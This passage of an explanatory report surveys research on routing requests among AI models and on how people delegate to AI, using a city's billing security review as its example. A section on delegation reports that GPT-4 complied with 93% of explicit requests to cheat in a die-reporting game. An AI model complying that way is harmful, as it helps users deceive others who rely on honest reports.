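*p*(*q*, *m*) = (number of those *k* requests that *m* answered correctly) / *k*

If the ten past requests closest to the official's are all about payment code, and the security model was right on eight, the general model on seven and the cheap one on three, the router picks the security model. This assumes that the same models do well on similarly worded requests. Similar wording is a reasonable sign of similar subject matter but a doubtful sign of similar difficulty. Two cities could ask for a billing review in almost the same words even though one system has an ordinary security flaw and the other has a flaw that only one model would find.

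Both methods need graded answers. For their own benchmark, Lu and colleagues checked multiple-choice answers against the correct letter and mathematics answers against the correct number, and they ran tests on code. They used a language model as a judge for only a small share of requests, where a correct answer could take too many forms for a simple comparison.

### What a router has to beat

The obvious alternative to a router is to use the best model for everything, and this is surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose model A answers 80% of requests correctly, model B answers 70%, and both are right on 60%. Out of every 100 requests:

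| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 60 | 20 |
| A is wrong | 10 | 10 |

On 70 of these requests the choice makes no difference, because both models are right or both are wrong. Exactly one is right on the other 30. An oracle router would get all 30 and reach 90%. A router that chooses correctly on a share *c* of them scores 60 + 30*c* percent. Always using A gets 20 of the 30, for a score of 80%, so a router must choose correctly on more than two thirds of them to do better. Choosing by coin toss would average 75%.

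A clue can be real and still not improve routing. Suppose requests mentioning databases make up 6 of the 10 that only B gets right and 6 of the 20 that only A gets right. The word is twice as common among B's requests, but a router that switched from A to B whenever it appeared would gain six correct answers and lose six. If the word appeared in only 4 of A's 20, the router would gain six and lose four, for a score of 82%. The word would then be three times as common among B's requests, and using it would close a fifth of the gap between always choosing A and the oracle.

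A router trained to be right as often as possible will therefore choose A nearly every time unless the clues are strong.

### The routing plateau

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues published a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using six different encoders. The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 percentage points of one another on average, but the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. On the team's own benchmark, which has nine models and questions from 57 datasets, the best methods got about 68.4% right and the oracle 82.7%. Nearest-neighbour routing, one of the simplest methods, was never more than 0.35 points behind the best method.

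Lu and colleagues call this the routing plateau. They attribute it to routers learning mostly which models are good overall, and little about which model suits a particular request. In the example above, the routers have learned that A is better than B.

The team called a request hard if few models in the pool answered it correctly, which for nine models meant three or fewer. Correct answers to hard requests were spread more evenly across the pool, but routers still chose the model with the best overall record about as often as they did on other requests. Hard requests were a minority on every benchmark but accounted for between 53% and 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. On the hard requests in the nine-model benchmark, the nearest-neighbour router picked a correct model 34% of the time. Picking at random would succeed between 11% and 33% of the time, depending on whether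 one, two or three models were right.

The team also tested how often the router scored a model that got a request right above one that got it wrong. On the nine-model benchmark, the nearest-neighbour router did so in 66.5% of pairs. A coin toss would get 50%, but a router can beat that without using the request at all. In the example with A and B, always ranking A first would get 66.7%.

Some pairs of leading routers chose different models for as many as 70% of requests, yet two routers typically differed in accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each solved about as many requests that the other missed.

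To test whether the routers needed more examples, Lu and colleagues enlarged their benchmark's training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371. This alone raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 0.47 points. Training the encoder along with the rest of the router added 0.42 points alone, and using a larger encoder added 0.13. All three changes together added 1.24 points, which left the routers 13.27 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router matched their average with the larger encoder and the extra requests, but without training its encoder.

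A separate team had reached a similar result in January. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routers on 21 datasets with 33 models. One part of the study used 20 small models of similar size. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, list the average accuracies from that part:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
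| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The best router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. It did slightly worse than a rule that picks a model based only on which dataset the question comes from. Li and colleagues suggest that much of routers' gain comes from distinguishing broad subjects, such as mathematics and programming. On the 410 requests that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers scored 24.6% and 23.2%.

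Routing did better at its original purpose, saving money. In the other part of the study, which used 13 larger models, GPT-5 was the best single model. The best router either beat GPT-5's accuracy by about 4% or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers could not match GPT-5 at any price. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms, but the comparison is loose because that router chose from its own list of models. Developers have since replaced these models, and the savings depend on current prices.

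Li and colleagues found that even the oracle gained less and less from each model added to the pool, and that a few well-chosen models could beat a larger random set. A city's choice of which three models to allow may matter more than its choice of router.

### How much of the gap is real?

An oracle router is a strange baseline because it effectively chooses a model based on the answers. If ten models each have an independent 20% chance of getting a request right, purely by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the oracle gets credit whenever that happens. A router that chooses before the models answer can't do better than 20%, because nothing distinguishes them at that point.

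Shihab and colleagues make this distinction exact. Let *Z* be whatever the router sees before choosing, such as the wording of the request, and let *μ*ₘ(*Z*) be the true chance that model *m* is right, given *Z*. The best possible router picks the model with the highest *μ*ₘ(*Z*) every time, and its accuracy is the average of those highest values. This gives an order:

best single model ≤ best possible router ≤ oracle

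In the example with ten models that succeed only by luck, the best possible router scores 20% and the oracle 89%. Benchmarks measure existing routers and the oracle, but nobody knows how well the best possible router would do on real requests. The failure of 21 routers doesn't settle this, because a better method might find clues in the wording that they missed. Several papers from 2026 give some idea of how much of the measured gap between routers and the oracle is illusory.

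Randomness in the models' answers could explain the oracle's lead over the best router. To test this, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each test question and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were. Ten models that each had a 20% chance of answering correctly would nearly always fail to meet this standard, so it would remove most lucky successes. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead remained.

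Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, examined a related error, in which researchers estimate each model's chance of success from a few answers, take the highest estimate, and so tend to pick a model that got lucky. The team ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and corrected for this. The oracle's average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.8%, while the best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. The correction was larger on some benchmarks, including 4.5 points on one programming test.

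Fowler and colleagues' figures also suggest that luck matters more when each model answers only once, as in most routing benchmarks. They estimate that someone who saw one answer from every model, and could always recognise a correct one, would score 91.7%, which is 9.3 points above the best single models. Someone who knew only each model's exact chance of answering correctly would gain 6.4 points. About three tenths of the one-answer gap on these benchmarks is therefore luck that no forecast could capture. Lu and colleagues found a smaller share, probably because the models, questions and corrections differ.

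The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, refers to the share of errors that would be eliminated if every model answered ten times and a free, perfect judge picked out a correct answer. Perfectly choosing a model for each task beforehand would cut errors by 54%. The difference comes from checking outputs. All eleven authors list Martian as an affiliation.

Faulty marking can also distort the measured gap between models. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on 51,689 requests and used one of the four as the judge. On a general-knowledge test, the largest model led the smallest by 15.9 points according to the judge's marks, but by 28.9 points when the researchers compared the chosen letters with the answer key. On medical exam questions, the judge's marks overstated the lead, giving 50.7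 points instead of 40.4. The judge had given full marks to confident, well-organised medical prose that ended in the wrong answer. Length limits also cut off 65% of the general-knowledge answers before the models had finished.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that estimates of what routing could gain are "substantially inflated". Their figures support only the weaker claim that bad marks can make the gain look larger or smaller than it is. Their result about training is more worrying. They trained routers on 12,000 everyday instructions, and by the judge's marks the smallest model was good enough for 79% of them. Standard routers then sent every request to the smallest model. Routers trained on random numbers instead of the requests did the same, so the lopsided marks were enough to explain the behaviour. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that such a router ignores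 the request.

Another objection is that the gap is real, but closing it may not require a trained router. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. Because 5.37% of the scores changed between two runs with identical settings, Lee counted a model as right on a question only if it was right both times. By that rule, Claude Opus 5 got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, a gap of 29.

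Lee then assigned one fixed model to each type of question, such as mathematics or coding. This recovered 21 of the 29 questions. Also choosing by language recovered two more, and Lee decided that the remaining six were too few to justify building a trained router. A version of the table that cost about half as much got 262 questions right for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69.

These results probably overstate how well the table works, because Lee chose the models and scored them on the same 294 questions. With 14 models compared on 42 questions of each type, some may have come first by luck. The questions of each type also came from a single dataset. In the *LLMRouterBench* averages, picking the best model for each dataset, also in hindsight, closed only about a fifth of the gap. That study used small models and one answer per question, which may explain part of the difference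 from Lee's results. But the difference is too large to safely treat the claim in Lee's title as a general rule.

Shihab and colleagues give the most cautious estimate of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each request. They ran eight small models on four benchmarks and calculated intervals that account for choosing the best single model after seeing the scores. The measured gaps ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points. The lower ends of the 95% intervals ranged from 1.6 to 18.1, so there was a real gap on every benchmark, though on some it could be small. The best router that saw only the request recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the measured gap. After accounting for the number of routing policies they had tried, the researchers could not show that any of them beat the best single model.

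Models succeed on different requests, and these differences remain after repeated answers and careful statistics are taken into account. How much routing could gain from them is much less certain, and router vendors should not present the full gap to the oracle as a customer's potential gain. Routers have so far closed a small part of that gap, mostly by recognising the type of work.

### When the choice matters most

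The official's choice of model hardly matters if all three of the city's candidates would find the serious hole in the billing system. If only one would, the choice determines whether the city learns of the hole, and routers do worst on this kind of request. The official can't tell from the request how many of the models would find the hole. Researchers can label a request hard only after marking every model's answer to it.

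An official who sees only a router's average accuracy cannot tell how well it does on the requests where the choice of model matters. In the earlier calculation, the city needed an error rate below 9.1%, but on the hard requests in the nine-model benchmark, the nearest-neighbour router chose a model that was wrong about 66% of the time. That benchmark uses exam questions, so the error rate for security reviews could be higher or lower.

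The dependence on known answers is at least as serious a problem. The routers that Lu and colleagues compared all learned from answers that a person or program had already marked. Their enlarged benchmark contains 2.8 million such marks, which they could produce mostly by machine because exam questions come with answer keys and programming exercises come with tests. The city's billing system has no answer key. An AI judge could mark the answers instead, but one that rewards confident medical prose may also reward a confident security report.

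A general program that has not been trained for routing needs no marks, but the one test of this approach went badly. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) asked two fast decision models, which pick an option from a short list, to choose between a cheap and a strong language model for 400 requests. The cheap model was good enough for half of them. One decision model answered "cheap" 99.5% of the time and so scored 50%. The other also did no better than chance, and its share of "cheap" answers rose from 58.5% to 82.3% when Li reversed the order of the two options. Li warns that the correct choices in this test are "partly a coin toss", because most of the questions were multiple-choice and each model had answered only once. The test did not include full language models acting as orchestrators, which may choose better, or methods that estimate reliability without known answers.

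A fixed table like Lee's may be the most useful result of this research for the official. If programmers elsewhere had graded reviews of many billing systems, they could publish which model did best on old programs and which on modern web systems, and a city could follow the table without any router. The official would need to find out which kind of system the city has, and the supplier could probably tell them.

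## Do people know when to delegate, and to which system?

A table of results only helps someone who uses it well, and that person must first decide whether to delegate the task at all. In most experiments on this decision, a person either does a task or gives it to a single AI system, so the person is both the router and one of the available workers. The official who can't read code doesn't have that choice, but the experiments also show how well people judge their own abilities and an AI's, and the official has to judge both.

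### Knowing one's own limits

The best-known experiment used an image-recognition program that predates modern chatbots. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had 449 online workers label 100 photographs each, choosing from ten options and earning five cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone. Others knew the AI's overall accuracy and could delegate photographs to it. They didn't see its answers, so nobody checked them before they counted.

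In a third group, the AI routed the photographs. It used its own answer if its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used a person's answer. The researchers calculated this group's results afterwards, using answers from people who had labelled every photograph.

| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
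| Person may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI may delegate to a person | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between them for every photograph | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate produced a small gain that could be due to chance, and they would have done better by delegating everything to the AI. When the AI delegated instead, it gained 10 of a possible 12.9 points. Only three of the 146 people it was paired with brought the result below what the AI achieved alone.

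Fügener and colleagues attribute the difference to metaknowledge, the ability to judge one's own capabilities accurately. The AI's confidence scores averaged 76.9%, almost exactly its real accuracy. People could tell easy photographs from moderately hard ones. They delegated about 2% of the photographs that everyone labeled correctly and about 18% of those that 70% of people labeled correctly. But they did not delegate harder photographs more often, even those that hardly anyone could label.

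The researchers then tested whether people lacked a good rule for delegating or disliked giving work away. They asked another 453 people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate every photograph rated below 4, and a computer did this automatically for another group. The rule is sound for anyone whose certainty is accurate, because delegating a photograph they would get wrong can't lower their score. Both groups delegated far more than people who chose freely, but the automatic rule raised accuracy by just 2.7 points and the advice by 1.9, which could be chance. Neither group did detectably better than the AI alone.

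People's certainty gave some indication of whether they were right. Of the photographs they kept when they chose freely, they got 43% right at certainty 1 and 87% right at certainty 4. But keeping a photograph improves the result only if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. Many of the photographs people felt sure about were probably easy for the AI too.

In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of an AI could improve people's metaknowledge. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four flats or delegate the predictions to an AI. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the real price. Some agents first saw charts of how the AI's predictions changed with features such as living space and year of construction.

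| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Predictions delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, delegated and kept together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents don't seem to have learned more about prices from the charts. The explanations brought no improvement when agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing a flat's details. The agents' confidence did change, mainly where the AI's reasoning differed from their own. The gain was large, but delegating everything would have given an average error of only €113,524.

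A second experiment, in which 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans, shows more clearly what was missing. Metaknowledge has two parts. Calibration is whether people's overall confidence matches their overall success rate, and resolution is whether they are more confident on the cases they get right. A loan officer who expects to be right two times out of three, and is, has good calibration but poor resolution if they are just as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

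Explanations shrank the gap between expected and actual performance from 11.8 points to 4.2, but they improved resolution, the ability to tell easier loans from harder ones, much less. Earlier participants had been right on 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones, a difference of 34 points. The workers' confidence on the two kinds of loan differed by only 2.3 points without explanations and 5.2 with them. Routing tasks one at a time depends on resolution, which was weak even among people who worked in the field.

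Von Zahn and colleagues warn that explanations can also cause over-reliance if they lower people's confidence without good reason. The charts showed how the AI made predictions but gave no evidence that the predictions were good. An official who reads an impressive account of how the security model works could come to over-rely on it in the same way.

### Guessing where an AI will succeed

People can also judge their own abilities well but misjudge the AI's. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Working alone, people expected to need 99 seconds and took 93.7. With a chatbot's help, they expected to need 43.3 seconds and took 86.2, so the chatbot saved them 7.5 seconds rather than the 55.7 they expected. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took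 10 seconds longer than working alone, partly because writing or pasting the request took time.

People used the chatbot on 38% of the easier tasks, although a separate group had predicted 20%. Practice with the chatbot didn't correct this overuse. People who had first done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it. Some may have wanted more accurate answers, which a comparison of time and effort would not capture.

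Predicting which tasks an AI will get right is even harder. Nobody can try a model on everything, so people infer from a few answers how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the "human generalization function". They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The resulting 18,972 examples covered 79 kinds of test.

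Their theory shows how a better model can give worse results. A model *f* that people choose tasks for has an average success rate of

Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*)

where *h* is the share of *f*'s work that consists of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if *f* answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A more capable model has more questions with *t* = 1. But it may also impress people into giving it questions it can't answer, which changes *h*.

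In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. Its user sees it do hard mathematics and gives it all three. Take 100 questions, of which 40 are arithmetic and 30 are from each kind of calculus:

| | Arithmetic model | More capable model |
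|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs nothing | 40 | 70 |
| Value if a wrong answer costs 10 | 40 | −230 |

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with people's expectations, using a program trained on the survey to stand in for the people. GPT-4 came first when a user would rely on any answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but last when the user required 99%. The eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 still came first at 90%, which is close to the official's threshold when a wrong report does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the reversal is common, and all eight models are now old.

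Other research supports the worry that people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that language models sometimes miss Japanese quiz questions that most people find easy, although the best systems answer over 90% of questions in one competition. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people rated decision aids with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than aids with the opposite pattern of errors, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Someone who chooses a system by intuition may therefore prefer one that fails where they would, even though that system would add the least to their own abilities.

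Teaching people where a model fails might help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined why an earlier attempt to do this had not made people more accurate when working with a language model. The researchers grouped school mathematics problems by skill and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of most of the model's errors.

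In the team's user study, the lessons made people better at predicting when a model would fail. Stringham and colleagues point out that this need not improve the final answers, because someone may correctly avoid the model and then be unable to solve the problem alone. For example, an official who learns that the security model does badly on very old programs can avoid using it on them but still needs someone to do the review.

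People may also need more than a model's record to delegate well. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 240 people an income-prediction task and let them delegate individual cases to an AI. One group saw background data, such as how many people in an occupation had high incomes. Another saw how accurate the AI was for different kinds of case, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Background data led people to delegate less, and the AI's record led them to delegate more, but only the group with both got significantly better results. A published table of model scores might therefore work better with information about how hard each kind of task is.

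### Assuming the AI would choose as they would

Some decisions have no correct answer because the best choice depends on what the person wants. The theory of total trust describes what people would have to believe to rationally delegate every decision, but their actual beliefs about AI may be wrong in a predictable direction. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. The participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy.

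Participants expected the AI to choose much as people do. When dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32. GPT-4o gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted a 51% chance that the AI would cooperate, but it did so 10% of the time. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's.

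People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average in the sharing problem predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Frequent AI users made this mistake to about the same extent. People projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, but their predictions about people were much more accurate on average.

He and colleagues show that this misperception leads people to delegate too much, and that a better AI can then make them worse off. Suppose a person would lose 100 by taking the default choice and more than that by studying the decision. If they delegate, the AI misses their ideal choice by *b*, for a loss of *b*², but they perceive only half of the miss.

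| | Older AI, *b* = 21 | Improved AI, *b* = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the person expects from delegating | 110 | 90 |
| Decision | Use the default | Delegate |
| Actual cost | 100 | 361 |

The improved AI is closer to what the person wants, but only by enough to lead them to a bad decision. Newer models may behave more as people expect than GPT-4o did. He and colleagues think people will still project their own preferences onto AI, because people's predictions of the AI's choices followed their own choices whatever the AI did. An official who would always put protecting card data before convenience might wrongly assume that the security model ranks weaknesses the same way.

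### What people ask for when they delegate

Handing over a task can also change what people are willing to request. Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies of this in *Nature* in 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. Some of the studies used a game in which people see the roll of a die, report the number, and earn more for higher numbers. The press release, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives these results:

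| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for an AI | About 75% |
| Chose the data that trained an AI | About half |
| Set an AI's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

People who set a goal for the AI system never had to ask for a false report, and this seems to have made cheating easier. Others chose training data from an honest player, one who cheated sometimes or one who reported a six for every die roll. In effect they were choosing among three AI systems, and about half chose one that would give false reports. They could predict well enough what each system would do, so knowing more about the systems would not have prevented the cheating.

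When a person openly asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and human agents in 42%. The most effective safeguard was a user instruction that specifically forbade cheating in the task. A router should therefore let people state rules as well as goals. An official under pressure to get the billing system approved might move a slider towards "quick approval" but hesitate to write "ignore minor problems with card storage". The written rule would also leave a record that an auditor could question.

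### Choosing among several systems, and managing unfamiliar work

Most of this evidence concerns one AI at a time. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiation, cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved structured delegation of decisions. Experiments in which people choose between rival models, as the official must, appear to be even rarer. Choosing among three unfamiliar systems should be at least as hard as judging one, because the person needs an accurate picture of each.

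People respond sensibly to clear information. In Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, 800 people played managers who assigned projects to a human or an AI, knowing how accurate each worker was and how much the human would enjoy the project. In the first experiment, one point of accuracy counted for about as much as 3.5 points of enjoyment. In the second, which labelled the stakes, participants gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were higher. The figure was 3.0 for low-stakes projects and 6.1 for high-stakes ones. But a real manager has to find out both the accuracy and the stakes.

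Without such figures, people may rely on other signs. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed adults about 45 uses of AI agents. People were keener to automate a task if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. None of these is evidence that the agent does the task well, and the experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that past use can reinforce a mistake. Many respondents wanted the AI to do most of the work while a human kept oversight or the final say, which protects them only if the human can tell when to overrule the AI.

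None of these experiments compares managers who have expertise in the work they assign with managers who don't, so they leave open whether managers need it. The estate agents show that expertise doesn't guarantee that people know their limits. Fügener and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training barely improved metaknowledge and trained experts sometimes had less of it than beginners. The official at least knows that they can't review code, and is unlikely to keep a job that the AI would do better.

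Expertise probably matters more for the rest of the decision. A programmer would see that a forty-year-old billing program is a different kind of job from a modern website, and could check a sample of each model's reports. A manager without that knowledge can ask someone else to classify the job and grade the samples, but then depends on that person's competence. In practice, someone involved needs to know the work, even if someone else makes the final choice.

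### Whether the skill survives

If AI systems take over most security reviews, fewer people will practise doing them. Yu and colleagues cite studies that associate AI use with loss of skill, lower confidence and worse performance without AI help. Their own experiments, like the other delegation experiments described here, were too short to measure such effects. Researchers have therefore barely tested whether people become worse at choosing AI systems after they stop doing the work themselves.

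People should keep some of their ability to judge when to delegate and to which system. A finance official will still know what a theft of card numbers would cost the city, and anyone can read an up-to-date record of which models did well. People are more likely to lose the ability to notice that a job is unusual or that a report has missed something.

The decline could be hard to see. Suppose a security model is right nine times in ten, and the competent reviewer from the earlier calculation initially passes 95% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. After some years without doing reviews, the reviewer might pass half of the bad reports.

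| | Reviewer in practice | Reviewer out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that pass | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Chance that a passed report is good | 98% | 94% |
| Value per review, if a wrong report costs 10 | 0.655 | 0.355 |

The check has lost almost half its value, but the city would see only that slightly more reports pass, which could look like an improvement in the model. To catch the decline, the city could occasionally slip in a report it knows is bad and see whether the reviewer rejects it. Having reviewers examine some systems without AI, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for delegated work in general, might slow the decline.

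Officials who never had the skill would be affected too, because the records they rely on come from people who can grade security reviews. If those people lose their skill, or nobody trains replacements, the records will gradually stop covering new kinds of software, and a router that learns from those records will have the same gap.

### The judgments a human router needs

A person who decides which AI system gets a task has to make four judgments. For the billing system, they are:

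1. What kind of task it is. "Security review" is too broad a label, and if the supplier can't say which kind of program the city has, that is a reason for caution.
2. What the person could recognise as wrong. The official should decide this before the report arrives and its confident tone has had any effect. If they couldn't recognise a missed weakness, their own reading doesn't count as a check, and the city should budget for someone else's.
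3. How often each system has been right on this kind of task. The official needs graded results for similar programs and the name of whoever graded them. A model's good answers to the official's questions about tax law are no substitute.
4. How much a wrong result would cost. If a wrong report does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, using a model unchecked is worthwhile only if it errs less than 1 / (1 + *k*) of the time.

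The official can make the second judgment alone and the fourth with help from colleagues who know the consequences of a breach. The supplier can probably help with the first. The third is the hardest to make, because it requires graded security reviews, and even an expert may not know everything a review has missed.

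## Can reliability be judged when nobody knows the right answers?

One way to judge reliability without an answer key is to ask several models the same questions and compare their answers. Models that are usually right will usually agree with one another, and a poor model will disagree with them more often. The pattern of agreement therefore contains information about accuracy.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

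Suppose the city's three models each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about the billing system, such as whether a visitor can change a payment on a certain page without logging in. The security model is right 90% of the time, the general model 80% and the cheap one 70%. The official doesn't know these figures and can only count how often each pair of models gives the same answer.

For a model with accuracy *p*, let *a* = 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. A pair's agreement score is the share of questions on which the two models agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, so that one model's mistake makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, then

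score(*i*, *j*) = *a*ᵢ · *a*ⱼ

The security and general models, for example, are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so they agree on 74%.

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and general | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Security and cheap | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| General and cheap | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Three scores are enough to find three unknown values of *a*. Multiplying the two scores that involve the security model and dividing by the remaining one cancels out the other models:

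*a*² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *a* is 0.8 and the security model's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% and 70% for the others.

The square root could also be −0.8. Three models that were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same scores, so the official has to assume that the models do better than guessing. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail on questions where a tempting wrong answer misleads all the models.

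Independence is a much riskier assumption. Suppose the security and general models share a parent model. They still get 10 and 20 questions in 100 wrong, but they now have 8 mistakes in common instead of 2. They agree on 86 questions and disagree on 14, for a score of 0.72. The cheap model's scores stay the same, and the calculation for the security model becomes

*a*² = 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96

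which gives an *a* of about 0.98 and an accuracy of 99%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security model | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| General model | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Cheap model | 70% | 70% | 66% |

Shared mistakes make the two related models look more reliable and the cheap model look less reliable, though the cheap model is no worse than before. The official could easily make the wrong decision and use the security model unchecked, because its estimated error rate is 1%. Its actual error rate is 10%, which is above the earlier limit of 9.1% for unchecked use.

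Sometimes an impossible estimate reveals the problem. If the general model made all ten of the security model's mistakes, the formula would put the security model's accuracy at nearly 102%. A fourth model allows another test, since every trio that includes the security model should give the same estimate of its accuracy.

That test fails when all the models share errors to the same degree, which can happen even if they are unrelated. Suppose every model gets the easy half of the questions right and has a 60% chance of answering each question in the hard half correctly. Each model's accuracy is 80%. Each pair's score is 1 on the easy half and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on the hard half, for an average of 0.52. Every trio then gives the same *a* of √0.52, or about 0.72, and so the same estimated accuracy of 86%, which is higher than the true 80%.

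### Routing without marked answers

Most requests need more than a yes or a no. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, adapted the idea to free text. They turn each answer into an embedding and measure how far apart the models' answers are. Let *D*ᵢ be the average squared distance between model *i*'s answers and the unknown ideal answers. If the models miss the ideal independently, the average squared distance *d*ᵢⱼ between two models' answers is *D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ, and three models again give three equations. Their solution is

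*D*₁ = ½ (*d*₁₂ + *d*₁₃ − *d*₂₃)

If the measured distances are 3, 5 and 6, *D*₁ is 1. If models 1 and 2 share errors that pull their answers together, so that *d*₁₂ is only 1.5, *D*₁ falls to 0.25 and model 1 looks much better than it is.

One version of Smoothie estimates how reliable each model is for each separate request. It only compares the answers that the models gave to the most similar other requests, so nobody has to evaluate those answers. A router could therefore choose a model before any of them starts a new job, as long as they have all done similar jobs before.

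On seven language tasks, each with a pool of smaller and a pool of larger models, Smoothie identified the best model in 9 of 14 cases, compared with about three for random picks. But with the smaller models, it did poorly on questions that have definite answers. On trivia, its chosen model got 32.1% right, slightly less than the 32.7% for a random choice, while the model that did best on marked examples got 38.7%. On reading comprehension, the figures were 60.7%, 59.6% and 66.4%, in the same order. These models are long out of date, but the weakness may still matter for the official, whose questions also have definite answers.

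More recently, *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used agreement in place of known answers when working out from data which variables directly cause which others. Three statistical programs propose links, and where all three agree, the method treats their answer as correct. It tests a language model on 30 of these agreed cases and uses the result to decide how much weight to give the model's answers on the disputed ones. In the largest test, the programs agreed on 96.6% of variable pairs and were right on 99.6% of those.

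Part of that success was probably easy to achieve, because most pairs of variables in such a network have no direct link. But the statistical programs work from measurements, so they are unlikely to share errors that a language model picked up from text. Peng and colleagues are less convincing when they assume that the model is as good on disputed cases as on agreed ones, because disputed cases are presumably harder.

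Training without human marks can also work well. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet's underlying model to label 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one chat assistant using these labels and another using human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the assistant trained without human labels scored lower on mathematics and code. This suggests that a model's own judgement can replace ordinary human labelling for many purposes, but it gives less support for relying on that judgement in code review.

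### How often models make the same mistake

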